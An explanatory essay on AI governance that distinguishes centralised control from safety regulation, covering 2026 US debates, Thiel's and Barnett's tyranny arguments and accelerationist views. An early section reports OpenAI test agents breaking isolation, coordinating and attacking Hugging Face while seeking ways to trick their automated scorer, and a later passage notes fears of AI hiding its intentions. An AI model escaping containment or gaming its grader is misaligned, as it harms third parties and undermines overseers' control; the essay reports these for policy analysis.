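# Whether centralised control of AI development differs from safety regulation

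## What centralised control and safety regulation mean

Centralised control of AI development means that one body builds the most capable AI itself, or decides case by case who may build it and for what. Safety regulation means that several independent developers must follow general, published rules, enforced by a body that builds no AI of its own. Many people who want AI built quickly believe that safety regulation turns into centralised control and leads to tyranny or a government-protected cartel. Others reply that setting rules for many developers is different from putting one authority over all of them. A smaller group would welcome a single controlled project as the safest way to build the technology. These positions are some years old, but they became an issue in US national politics in September 2026.

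The events behind that began in July, when OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of AI agents, which are programs in which a model takes many steps on its own. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, traced the attack to the test itself. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were searching for information about the automated scorer that would help them trick it into passing them.

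On 12 September Dario Amodei, head of the rival developer Anthropic, asked companies and governments in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to hold back gains in capability until safety work could keep up. He cited the break-in and the growing part that AI plays in building its own successors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day. President Trump refused on 13 September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" and that the United States had to stay ahead of China, though he allowed that some guardrails were possible (Mint, *Trump dismisses concerns over growing AI risks, rejects call to slow development*). Others saw the call as a power grab, and The Indian Express quoted both Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere and wrote of "a cartel by any other name", and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks, who doubted that the motive was altruistic. On 29 September Trump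 and the leaders of six companies, including Amodei, nevertheless signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits.

### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A model leaves this category without changing once better ones appear, so a rule needs a criterion that officials can measure. The usual choice is training compute, the total arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For language models, a common approximation is six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and every token (a word or piece of a word in the training text). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens thus takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That figure covers pre-training, the first stage, in which the model learns from a large body of data. Later stages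 add to it. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies, so it covers large models, which are not always the dangerous ones.

A developer releases open weights when it publishes the parameters of a finished model, also called its weights, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. No authority can recall the model once copies are on thousands of machines, so a regulator that wants to prevent its misuse has to act before publication. Open weights also spread the technology beyond the few firms that can afford to train it, and for that reason some people who accept outside checks want to protect open weights. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed independent auditors in September but asked for a frontier where open and closed models could both thrive, according to The Indian Express.

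Licensing forbids an activity until an authority permits it. It is easily confused with a power to block, which lets a developer go ahead unless the authority objects. If the authority does nothing, whether from overwork, caution or bad faith, a developer who needs a licence cannot proceed, but one subject only to a power to block can.

A pause is a halt to training models above some level, for a fixed or indefinite time. Pacing is milder. It slows capability gains so that safety work keeps up, while development continues. Amodei wrote in September that pacing did not mean halting training. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, went further and described a stop or pause as neither feasible nor desirable. Public discussion has not kept pausing and pacing distinct. PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) presents the September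 essay as a call to slow "or even 'pause'" development. Anthropic had partly invited that reading in June, when its co-founder Jack Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro asked for a mechanism to let developers and governments together slow or temporarily pause frontier work, as Quartz (2026) reported. The Democratic congressman Ro Khanna wanted a full pause, but only on self-improving AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*.

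Self-improving AI here means recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. It comes in degrees. Developers already use models to write code and run experiments for the next generation, with people directing the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "full recursive self-improvement" only for systems that could do all the work of building their successors. A law against any degree of self-improvement would stop much of what the leading companies now do, but one limited to full recursive self-improvement could leave today's AI-assisted research legal.

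Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. But on the day of the September accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and under the order the new term covers the same systems as the existing legal definition of AI, MeriTalk reported in *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is therefore about the frontier models that companies are building now. Campaigners who ask for a ban on superintelligence mean systems much more capable than those.

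### Two usages of "centralised"

Tom Davidson, a researcher who has written about how advanced AI could concentrate power, calls AI development centralised when just one project does pre-training. Rules that enforce good safety practice or gate-keep new training runs do not make it centralised, so even a strict licensing system falls outside the term. Davidson defines it this way because he worries that one project with sole command of an extremely powerful technology could lead to power concentration, in which a small group gains control over others that existing checks cannot undo. He expects the best versions of a world with several projects to include such regulation.

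The definition is useful because anyone can apply it by counting projects. Who owns the project does not matter, so development would be centralised if all of a private company's competitors went bankrupt, even without any action by a regulator, but not if three companies were working under tight state supervision. The count also depends on the territory considered, so a country with one national project has centralised its own development even if a rival country is training equally capable models.

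In the broader sense, control is centralised wherever a government, or a body it empowers, can refuse a developer permission to proceed. PJ Media discussed Amodei's essay alongside an account by Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, of meetings with Biden administration officials. According to Andreessen, the officials said that the government would "completely control" AI and that two or three big companies would work closely with it. This is one participant's recollection, and he said he was paraphrasing part of it. Even if the account is accurate, Davidson would not call two or three projects centralised, but most people would probably say a government that dictates what those companies do has central control of AI.

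HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) stretches the idea further, to outside auditors, whom it describes as "controlling the destiny of all AI development in the United States". Under Amodei's proposal, evaluators would inspect and report, while the government would hold the power to block a model. HotAir mainly objects to who the evaluators are, claiming that money and family ties bind them to Anthropic. That is a charge of regulatory capture, meaning regulation that comes to serve the firms it governs, often by keeping rivals out. The charge could be true however many developers the industry has.

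Part of the disagreement comes from these two usages. Suppose a law lets an agency stop a training run it judges dangerous, and five companies go on training models under that law. A follower of Davidson will say that development remains decentralised, while a reader of PJ Media will say that Washington has taken control. They may agree on all the facts, and they would disagree less if each explained what they meant by "centralised control".

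The broader usage of "centralised control" covers something that a count of projects can miss. An agency that must approve every large training run could approve one company's and refuse everyone else's, creating a single project without training anything itself. The definition at issue between regulators and their critics therefore has to include an authority that decides case by case who may build. The same agency would be a safety regulator if it had to approve any developer that met published criteria and defend its refusals in court. The difference is how much discretion the officials have. That discretion can grow without a change in the statute, and whether it does is an empirical question.

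### The measures in order of strength

Proposals for governing AI range from modest duties to report up to a monopoly over the whole world. In rough order of strength they are:

1. Disclosure: developers must report risk assessments and serious incidents.
2. Liability: a developer must pay for harm that its models cause.
3. Mandatory testing: a government agency or an approved outside body must test models for serious dangers.
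4. Power to block release: a regulator can keep a finished model off the market.
5. Licensing of training: nobody may start a training run above a compute threshold without a permit.
6. A speed limit: developers must wait, or hold back gains in capability, between one generation of models and the next.
7. A ban: the law forbids everyone to build some class of system, such as superintelligence.
8. A state-run project: a government builds the most capable models itself and shuts private developers out of the frontier.
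9. A world monopoly: one organisation has the sole right or ability, anywhere, to train the most capable models.

The ranking is based on how much an authority can prevent, and particular laws may well not fit the order. For example, heavy liability could cost a large developer more than a light testing requirement. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) similarly argues that audits are a fixed cost that a big company can easily absorb but a startup cannot, while liability scales with what a product does.

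How strict a rule is also differs from how much discretion it gives officials. A ban on superintelligence would prevent a great deal, but at least on paper it would bind every developer equally and give officials no room to favour some over others. Licensing prevents less but leaves more to officials' judgement. Someone who mainly fears arbitrary power might therefore prefer the ban, provided that enforcing it did not require even more arbitrary power.

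Under Davidson's definition, a state-run project is centralised control but a ban is not. The broader usage starts at the power to block release or earlier, and HotAir extends it to mandatory testing. People argue most about the measures between these points, and the latest proposals include several of them. Amodei's November principles would keep liability, let authorities block both release and training, and impose a wait of about 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help to build the next one, as Mynavi News reported in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The September accord includes none of these measures. Its signatories promised controls, internal checks, outside audits and board oversight without any legal duty, although they acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps" later, according to the text IANS quoted in *Trump, tech giants sign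 ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Congress may consider doing so in 2027, after Democrats take control of both houses in January. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that their leaders have joined calls for a bill.

### What people mean by "tyranny"

Critics of AI regulation often warn of tyranny, and so do critics of the AI companies. The word covers at least three different fears.

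One form of centralised control is a domestic police state, in which a government turns its powers of enforcement, or AI itself, against its own people. Bans and long pauses raise this worry most naturally, because a state that wants to be sure nobody is training a forbidden model has to know something about what people do with their computers. The PJ Media column illustrates a similar worry by contrasting police body cameras, which record only encounters with officers, with networks of roadside cameras that record and collate everything for the authorities. The amount of surveillance an AI rule would need depends on the rule, and a duty to publish risk assessments needs almost none.

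Another fear is of a world government that no one can escape. People under a police state can sometimes leave, and other countries can shelter them, criticise the regime or visibly do better. An authority over every country would remove those checks, and if it also held the only highly capable AI, it might last indefinitely. An agreement that any member state can leave is far from such an authority, even when some members are authoritarian, but a world monopoly over AI training comes much closer.

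The remaining fear is rule by one company, or by whoever controls its AI, which would not require a government. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, once said that Amodei "wants to control the entire industry", which Amodei called an outrageous lie, according to The Indian Express. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares some of this suspicion and thinks the public should stop entrusting Amodei with so much power. Unlike Amodei's opponents on the right, he wants regulation, because he does not trust the industry to police itself. The ruler would not have to be the company's owner. A few employees with privileged access to the models could be in a position to direct them, and so could officials who had taken over the company. The Hugging Face attack is a case of loss of control instead, since the agents carried it out without anyone directing them to.

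A measure can lower one of these dangers and raise another. A regulator that can block a model makes it harder for a company to dominate everyone else, but it also gives the state a new power. If a government nationalised the leading developer, the company's executives could no longer use its models to rule, but the models would then belong to people who already command the police and the army.

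## The argument that restraining AI leads to tyranny

Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, thinks that the usual lists of dangers to humanity omit totalitarian world government. In *Political Theology*, a Conversations with Tyler interview recorded with the economist Tyler Cowen in February 2024, Thiel added it to a list of nuclear weapons, climate change, biotechnology and AI. He finds the prospect "at least as scary as the others" and expects fear of those other dangers to bring it about.

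### Fear as the road to a world state

Thiel presents the idea through the Antichrist, the tyrant who in Christian prophecy rules the world shortly before its end, though the reasoning can stand without the theology. In two novels from the years before the First World War, by Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson, the Antichrist takes power through speeches that somehow hypnotise everyone. Thiel calls this a plot hole and gave his own explanation in the Hoover Institution's *Part II*, an interview from October 2024. Since 1945 people have been able to imagine a weapon that ends everything, so a leader who constantly talks about that danger and offers to remove it can ask for powers that nobody would otherwise grant. The leader offers "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. Thiel doesn't oppose peace or safety, but he said that when the alternative is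 total destruction, the slogan "gets you way more than it would have in 1750".

Thiel's favourite example is a 1946 film about atomic energy, *One World or None*. *Voyages to the End of the World*, a 2025 essay by Thiel and Sam Wolfe in First Things, describes the film as propaganda that made world government look like an immediate necessity. Thiel objects to the choice in the film's title because nobody wants no world, so one world wins by default. He argues that if people are asked to choose between "Antichrist or Armageddon?" instead, both answers look bad and they start looking for a third. He does not say that AI is harmless, and in both interviews he accepted that the familiar risks are real, but he would still worry more about the world state because hardly anyone else does. This neglect is a reason to give the world state more attention, but it has no bearing on how likely it is.

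Thiel told the Hoover Institution that a world government would be a tyranny because its power would have no check, since there would be "no outside left". He said people could not move somewhere with lower taxes or more freedom, and compared the result to an East Germany without an escape route. His interviewer mentioned the Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule, who thinks that very large governments can be benign if they leave each problem to the smallest unit able to solve it. Thiel replied that once a problem such as nuclear weapons becomes an absolute priority, decisions about it move to the top and stay there. He took this to an extreme for AI, saying that a government that wanted to stop anyone from programming it would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". Stopping everyone would require that kind of surveillance, but making a handful of companies test their models would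 not.

Thiel also makes an argument that does not depend on surveillance. He told the Hoover Institution that giving up dangerous technologies may be even more dangerous than keeping them, because in an economy that does not grow, one person can gain only at another's expense. He expects politics in such a society to turn nasty and then autocratic. According to *EA as Antichrist*, a summary of his views that neither endorses nor criticises them, Thiel regards AI as the only promising technology for avoiding stagnation. If he is right, a long halt to AI would also halt growth. But he offers the political prediction as an intuition, and an economy that kept using and improving today's models would still grow.

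Cowen thought the opposite danger more likely. He saw the world breaking into smaller pieces and found it hard to imagine, say, China taking over India. Thiel said he would have leaned the same way just after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when he might have expected terrorism everywhere. Instead, the attacks were followed by the Patriot Act and close monitoring of people and money. He returned to the theme in his recent lectures, describing "an incredible machinery of tax treaties, financial surveillance, and sanctions architecture", according to The Daily Beast's *Vance’s Billionaire Mentor Predicts We Are ‘Sleepwalking Into Armageddon’*. The example shows that governments can build intrusive systems across borders while promising safety, but those systems belong to many states that co-operate when it suits them, and no world government has come out of them.

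A second essay with Wolfe, First Things' *The Pope and the Antichrist*, appeared in the summer of 2026. Most of it is about Pope Benedict XVI, who Thiel and Wolfe argue believed he was living in the end times. Its villain is Hans Küng, a Catholic theologian who wanted the world's religions to agree on a common ethic as a basis for peace. They liken him to Solovyov's Antichrist, who wins people over with a bestselling book that has something for everybody. On this account, well-meaning people could bring about "totalitarian peace and safety" by consensus, without conquest. The essay is weak evidence of what Thiel thinks about AI policy. It mentions AI once, in a list of things the young are afraid of, and never mentions AI regulation, although Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, took the essay as a portrait of a technology regulator.

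Thiel made this argument more directly in two closed-door lectures in Nashville on 28 September and 5 October. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that he treated efforts to rein in AI as a path to centralised control and a "one world government". This puts him at odds with Amodei and Altman, and with Elon Musk, who had also backed the call for pacing.

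Walters (2026) reported in *Peter Thiel in Aspen* that Thiel had made a different charge there at the end of June, that Pope Leo XIV was unwittingly serving the Chinese communists by calling for AI regulation. A rule that slows only American companies may help China without creating a world authority, while a rule that also binds China would need some of the global power that Thiel fears. Anyone who accepts both charges will therefore object to almost any restraint strong enough to slow AI down.

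### The secular version

In 2023 a group of writers on AI risk debated whether to campaign for a pause, and two opponents of the idea reached Thiel's conclusion without relying on prophecy. One of them, the researcher Matthew Barnett, argued against an indefinite pause, by which he meant legal restrictions that hold back advanced AI for more than ten years and have no fixed end date. He thought the chance that society would impose one was between 10% and 50%.

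Governments could write such a pause into law, extend one they had meant to be short, or arrive at one through safety rules. For example, a law might require developers to prove that a system is safe before releasing it. Barnett doubted that anyone could meet this standard within decades, because the main worry about advanced AI is that it might hide its intentions even under close examination. If no one could meet the standard, the law would in practice be a ban. This is the most direct link between his argument and ordinary safety regulation.

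Barnett then asked what would keep countries in an indefinite pause. Governments broadly agree that they would gain from a high minimum tax on capital, yet tax havens survive because a country with lower taxes attracts money from all the others. A country that broke an AI pause would gain far more, perhaps becoming richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. Barnett concluded that a lasting pause would probably need a world government, and that creating one might mean war with countries that refused to join.

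Barnett next argued that the cost of building AI was falling. He inferred from an estimate of the human brain's computation that about 10²⁴ FLOP, which cost around $1 million in 2023, should eventually be enough to train a human-level system. The price of computation had halved every two or three years since 1945, so even if an international ban on hardware made chips about ten times as expensive, ordinary progress could cancel the increase within a decade. Better methods also cut costs. By one estimate, the compute needed for a given level of performance in computer vision halved every nine months. If both trends held for AI in general, the cost would halve about every seven months, and a tenfold price rise would last only about two years.

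A government can ration chips, but better AI methods come from small experiments and published papers. Barnett argued that to stop those, the authorities would have to suppress what people ordinarily regard as free speech. He concluded that a global police state was plausibly the only way to sustain the pause for "more than a few decades". He called this conclusion uncertain and did not accuse the pause's supporters of wanting a police state. He added that even a temporary pause might do lasting damage, and pointed to the political differences that remain between eastern and western Germany.

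Barnett would have preferred a police state to an AI catastrophe if the catastrophe were clearly imminent. But in 2023 he thought the case for expecting one was abstract and had little to do with how real systems behaved. He cited GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, which he said mostly understood and followed human morality. This part of his argument is weaker now that real AI agents have attacked Hugging Face, although the attack was nowhere near a catastrophe.

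Nora Belrose, who studies the inner workings of AI models, opposed a pause on two independent grounds. First, she thought a global pause that achieved its supporters' aims was unlikely, and that a pause in only some countries would drive research underground or to countries with looser rules. Second, she argued that if a global pause did succeed, the institutions enforcing it would greatly raise the risk of permanent tyranny. She called such a tyranny an existential catastrophe, meaning one that permanently destroys humanity's prospects, whether or not anyone survives. She referred readers to Barnett for how it could come about. Her own contribution was to put permanent tyranny in the same class as extinction. If that is right, showing that a pause lowers the risk of extinction is not enough to justify it. Quintin Pope, another participant, argued that AI tends to centralise power even without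 a pause.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world and Caplan's lasting tyranny

Thiel and Barnett both cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn balls that were good or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Bostrom's best-known illustration is an imaginary world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from common materials. Even if most people in that world were decent, the few who were not would be enough to destroy civilisation.

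Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation changes in certain basic ways. At present, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, the world has no dependable way to solve problems that need every country's co-operation, and human motives vary so much that somebody will always be willing to do harm. If anyone could build a devastating bomb, a state would need preventive policing that could intercept almost every attempt. If governments had reason to do something that risks devastation, the remedy would be effective global governance. To show what the policing might look like, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones. Software would interpret the recordings in real time and alert officers, who could send a drone or a police unit.

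Thiel told Cowen that Bostrom's essay was about how to stop all the AI risks, and that its answer was global government and policing. The paper deals with any sufficiently cheap and destructive technology, not only AI, and Bostrom made no overall recommendation. He did not assert that the hypothesis was true, only that it would be unreasonable to feel sure it was false. If it is true, that counts in favour of stronger policing and governance, but he deliberately gave the collar an Orwellian name and wanted readers to weigh other considerations, including the danger that a despot would inherit the system.

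The economist Bryan Caplan had already explained in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) why such a despot might never fall. Among the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century, Nazi Germany lost a war, while the Soviet Union and China became less totalitarian after Stalin and Mao died and less zealous successors took over. The existence of freer countries also mattered. Leaders and subjects could see that people elsewhere lived better, and a regime that sealed its borders to hide this fell behind in wealth and weapons. A totalitarian world state would have no foreign enemy to defeat it and no richer neighbour for its people to compare it with, so it could isolate them from new ideas without falling behind rivals. The ruler's death would still threaten the regime, unless medicine could postpone it.

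Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance of a totalitarian world government arising, from any cause, within the next thousand years and lasting for a thousand more. He also warned, well before Thiel's lectures, that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the justification for a world government.

### The argument in five premises

Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. Restraint on AI must be global, because any country left out can build the technology and reap the rewards.
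2. It must be lasting, because nobody knows how to show that advanced AI is safe, and the reasons for building it do not go away.
3. Enforcement must reach ever smaller actors, because hardware gets cheaper and methods improve.
4. Whoever holds the power to enforce such a rule will sooner or later abuse it.
5. Nobody will be able to undo the abuse, because a world authority has no rivals and its subjects have nowhere to go.

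The conclusion is that effective restraint on AI ends in a permanent tyranny over the whole world. Each premise builds on those before it, so the conclusion can be much less likely than any single premise. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%. Someone who agrees with Belrose about the stakes would still find 33%, or even 3%, alarming.

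How much of this applies to a policy depends on the policy's purpose. A lasting ban on superintelligence has to be global, since it fails if anyone anywhere builds one. Disclosure, liability, mandatory testing and a power to block release can all work in one country, which can impose them on any company that does business there. A national limit on the pace of AI development reduces the lead of that country's developers, which creates pressure for an international deal, but a country can set the limit without one.

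Permanent testing rules need not hold the technology back permanently. A developer that passes can proceed, so the gap between what is possible and what is legal does not have to keep growing, as it would under a ban. Barnett's impossible test is the exception, because no developer could pass it. The standard of proof in a testing law therefore matters as much as whether the law exists.

Whether enforcement must reach smaller actors depends largely on whether the compute threshold stays fixed. If a licensing law sets it permanently, universities, small firms and eventually hobbyists will cross it as computing costs fall. If officials raise it as the frontier advances, the law will continue to cover only a few large developers, and anyone will be able to legally train models that were once at the frontier. That may be acceptable for safety regulation, but it would defeat a ban on building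 a particular capability, because the capability remains just as dangerous when it becomes cheaper to build. How much surveillance such a ban would need is a separate and disputed question.

The premise about abuse applies most widely, because it covers every measure that gives officials discretion, starting with the power to block a model. It applies most strongly to a state-run project. But a national regulator that abuses its power still faces courts, elections and the possibility that people and companies will move abroad. Only a world monopoly, or a worldwide system for enforcing a ban, would remove all the outside checks that Caplan describes.

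All five premises therefore apply to a lasting global ban or a world monopoly, but only a few apply to the measures that legislators are most likely to pass. Barnett made a similar distinction. He was sympathetic to compulsory liability insurance for AI companies and to licences for deploying powerful systems. When David Manheim, who supported a moratorium, said that he wanted permanent restrictions on dangerous systems while safe ones went ahead, Barnett answered that he did not object to locking in good rules if anyone knew how to write them. Thiel does not make this distinction in his lectures, so a listener could conclude that an audit requirement and a world government differ only in degree.

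### Replies

Zach Stein-Perlman, who took part in the 2023 debate, thought that global totalitarianism was extremely unlikely and that campaigning for a pause would make it only slightly more likely. He could not picture Western countries agreeing to the kind of surveillance Bostrom imagined. He thought people and states would almost certainly let AI development resume if the alternative was totalitarianism. He added that most of the benefit of campaigning for a pause would come from outcomes short of an indefinite pause.

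Barnett said he was baffled by the phrase "extremely unlikely". He pointed out that about 26% of the world's population lives in closed autocracies, that Hitler's Germany, Stalin's Soviet Union and Mao's China were among the most influential states of the twentieth century, and that governments have grown enormously over the past two hundred years. To argue that national rule could become global, he relied on Bostrom's observation that human societies have moved from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and now to international bodies. This is the weakest part of his answer. Few people would dispute that totalitarian countries are common, but global rule has no precedent. The United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193 now, largely because empires broke up.

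Barnett also had a reply that does not depend on these odds. If people would abandon a pause rather than live under a police state, then an indefinite pause will fail, which is a reason not to campaign for one. This objection is much milder than the original charge that a pause would enslave everyone for good, because a policy that people abandon when it becomes intolerable wastes effort and perhaps time.

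Another reply is that AI could itself make totalitarianism easier, so leaving it unrestrained would not protect against tyranny. Caplan's analysis supports this, since he expected new technology to strengthen a regime's hold on its subjects. Monitoring every keystroke would once have required a vast number of people, but capable AI could do most of that work. Barnett accepted that there was "a decent argument" here, but thought it self-defeating to build a totalitarian state to prevent one. His objection applies to restraints that require a totalitarian state, but not to lighter rules, which might reduce the danger from AI with little loss of freedom.

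Thiel shares some of this worry. He once asked why, if cryptocurrency is libertarian, people should not call AI communist, and he told Cowen he was uneasy about how strongly AI seemed to reward scale. Yet the tyrant in his lectures opposes technology. Blaze Media's *A tech-fueled Antichrist would be bad. Obsessing over the Antichrist is worse*, a reply from the American right, asks why a world ruler would want to stop progress when the next breakthrough might just as easily add to his power. Thiel's answer is that new technology could threaten the ruler's authority. That is plausible for inventions anyone can use, but much less so for those only a government can afford.

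Thiel's own business has drawn the sharpest criticism. Palantir provides surveillance capacity to American intelligence agencies and the Defense Department, and its contracts with the Trump administration have helped the government deport immigrants and collect sensitive data on Americans, according to Contending Modernities' *A Tale of Two Cities*. Causeur's *L’Antéchrist, c’est les autres*, a French commentary, accuses him of building the technical foundations of the system he says he dreads. Lichtenberg notes that Thiel's Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate him. He allows that Thiel may be sincere, but objects that the theology ends the debate, because nobody can discuss the details of a rule in good faith with someone who believes that the people who wrote it serve the Antichrist.

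This criticism does more to weaken the idea that leaving AI unrestrained prevents a surveillance state than to weaken the five premises. Palantir's customers bought these tools without any law restraining AI, from a company whose chairman opposes such laws. But that does not refute the premises, and Barnett's reasoning about chip prices and tax havens does not depend on Palantir.

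## The case for rapid building by many competing developers

Many people who want AI built quickly think the best protection against domination by a state or company is to have many competing developers and as many people as possible using what they build. They make no prediction about world government. They disagree about how much law this approach needs, and some would accept strong restraints in an emergency.

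### Growth and the cost of delay

Marc Andreessen made the economic case in two essays in 2023. At the end of the first, *Why AI Will Save the World*, he argued that large AI companies should build as fast and aggressively as they can, but without regulatory capture or a government-protected cartel (passage reproduced by buchman.co.il, *Why AI will save the world*). He also wanted start-ups to have the same freedom, open-source AI to face no regulatory barriers, and governments to use AI to defend society against its misuse. He thought the greatest danger was that China would come to dominate AI.

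Marc Andreessen published his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. According to Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023), it praises technology as an engine of growth and abundance, and calls a pause in AI development that lets preventable deaths happen "a form of murder". Fortune (2023) objected that AI could also end lives.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on that objection. If AI would prevent a tenth of the world's roughly 60 million annual deaths, a pause that delayed this by a year would result in 6 million more deaths. If the pause also lowered the chance that AI kills everyone, the expected number of lives saved would be about 8.2 billion multiplied by the reduction in that chance. The two numbers are equal when the reduction is about 0.07 percentage points. Someone who thinks a pause would lower the risk by more than that should favour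 it, even counting only people alive today. Andreessen can leave out the lives a pause might save because he thinks the risk is imaginary. In a passage quoted by Fudzilla (2023), he wrote that AI is a machine and will no more come alive than a toaster will.

The effective accelerationists, an online movement that began in 2022, go further. They hold that life and civilisation tend to grow by capturing more energy, and that markets are better than planners at finding ways to do this. In their founding notes, they profess no particular allegiance to biological life. Their best-known figure is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posted under the name Beff Jezos. Andreessen listed Jezos among the "patron saints" of his manifesto, although Andreessen's own essays are about human prosperity.

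Neither growth nor saved lives would by themselves prevent domination, since one very productive company could supply both. For that, Andreessen relies on competition.

### Start-ups and the cartel charge

In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) argue that start-ups have to compete with incumbents that have better-known brands, more customers and more money, and that start-ups which grow large then stifle competition by lobbying for rules newcomers cannot meet. They write that the usual result has been "government-enforced monopolies and cartels", followed by stagnation. Their venture capital firm, a16z, backs or opposes politicians according to how they treat start-ups. It also invests in start-ups, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome, as the big AI companies do.

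In 2023, Andreessen compared the campaign for AI safety to Prohibition, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers supported because it made them rich. He cast the heads of some AI companies as the bootleggers, who would profit from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors".

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* gives the fullest version of the charge against the call for pacing. It argues that frontier companies lose money because each has to keep spending to stay ahead, and that if all slowed down together, each could spend less without fear of being overtaken. Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, and for ways to check that everyone kept their commitments. The article compares these checks to the published freight rates that once stopped railway companies from secretly undercutting one another. It also recalls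 that a plan for trade associations by Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, helped inspire the National Recovery Administration of the 1930s, under which American industries wrote their own codes of competition.

The economic logic is sound, since a cartel has to reach an agreement, detect cheating and keep newcomers out, and a joint slowdown requires at least the first two. But an antitrust waiver limited to conversations about safety would leave price-fixing illegal. The companies' motives also do not determine whether slowing down is wise, just as bootleggers' profits did not determine whether Prohibition was good policy.

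The Dossier makes a variant of the charge, in which people who warn about AI risk seek influence instead of profit. It accepts that most of them are sincere, but argues that they want to become "permanent gatekeepers" who decide which opinions a model may learn and express. It predicts that "safety" will be defined as broadly as it was when social media companies moderated posts about COVID.

On 13 September David Sacks, who now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, told Amodei and Altman to go ahead and slow down. In a post that Townhall quotes at length, he argued that their two companies had a duopoly at the frontier and needed nobody's permission. He said caution was good business, because a company whose model enabled a serious cyberattack would face enormous product liability and customers already avoided unpredictable models. He told them to stop asking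 for an antitrust waiver or for an approval process "that supersedes product liability".

That last phrase refers to a real problem in American law. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device bars many state-law suits against its maker. If Congress gave developers of approved AI models the same protection, people harmed by those models could find it harder to sue than they do now. Amodei's November principles would keep developers liable, which answers this part of the complaint.

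Events since September support Sacks in one respect, because OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down without needing a waiver. OpenAI has said it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month, at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. It also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026). But Amodei wants every developer to wait 60 to 90 days, and he acknowledged that 14 was far fewer. The difference roughly indicates how much a company will slow down while its rivals are free not to.

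Liability is itself a legal restraint. Constantin (2026) points out in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that from 9 December the European Union will apply strict product liability to standalone software. Under strict liability, an injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but need not show that the maker was careless. Judges therefore have to decide what counts as a defective model. Liability suits people who fear a central authority, because anyone harmed can sue, many courts hear the cases, and no official can refuse permission in advance. But the state still writes the rules, and a large enough damages award can close a company. The European Union also uses regulation alongside liability, since its AI Act places duties on the developers of the largest models.

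### Openness as a defence

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, opposes licences for a different reason. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) responds to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper whose writers included employees of OpenAI and Google. *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed safety standards for frontier models and suggested that governments might license their use and possibly their training.

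Howard points out that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, can do harm in the wrong hands however carefully someone makes it. A regulator that insists on safety must therefore keep the model away from the public and allow only a restricted service, such as a chatbot. The company's staff keep the full version, which they can study, alter and use to build its successor. If AI becomes extremely powerful, their advantage will grow with each generation. Everyone else who wants power will then try to steal the weights, build a rival model (a leading one cost about $100 million in 2023), or get a job at the company or the licensing board. Howard thought such a board could become the most powerful group in the world.

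His argument was about powerful AI. If progress stalled, he thought, licensing would be a waste and might lead to some regulatory capture, but society could live with it. Most people see powerful AI as a reason for licensing, but he feared licensing more the more he thought AI could do.

Howard wants open weights and rules on how models are used. He would hold people liable for putting a model to harmful use, but toolmakers generally only if they were negligent. Anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and some connections would first need safety checks and an audit. He also wants governments to secure the points where digital plans become physical harm, such as machines that print DNA. He concedes that this would be a big job, but thinks it would be smaller and less intrusive than controlling the world's computers.

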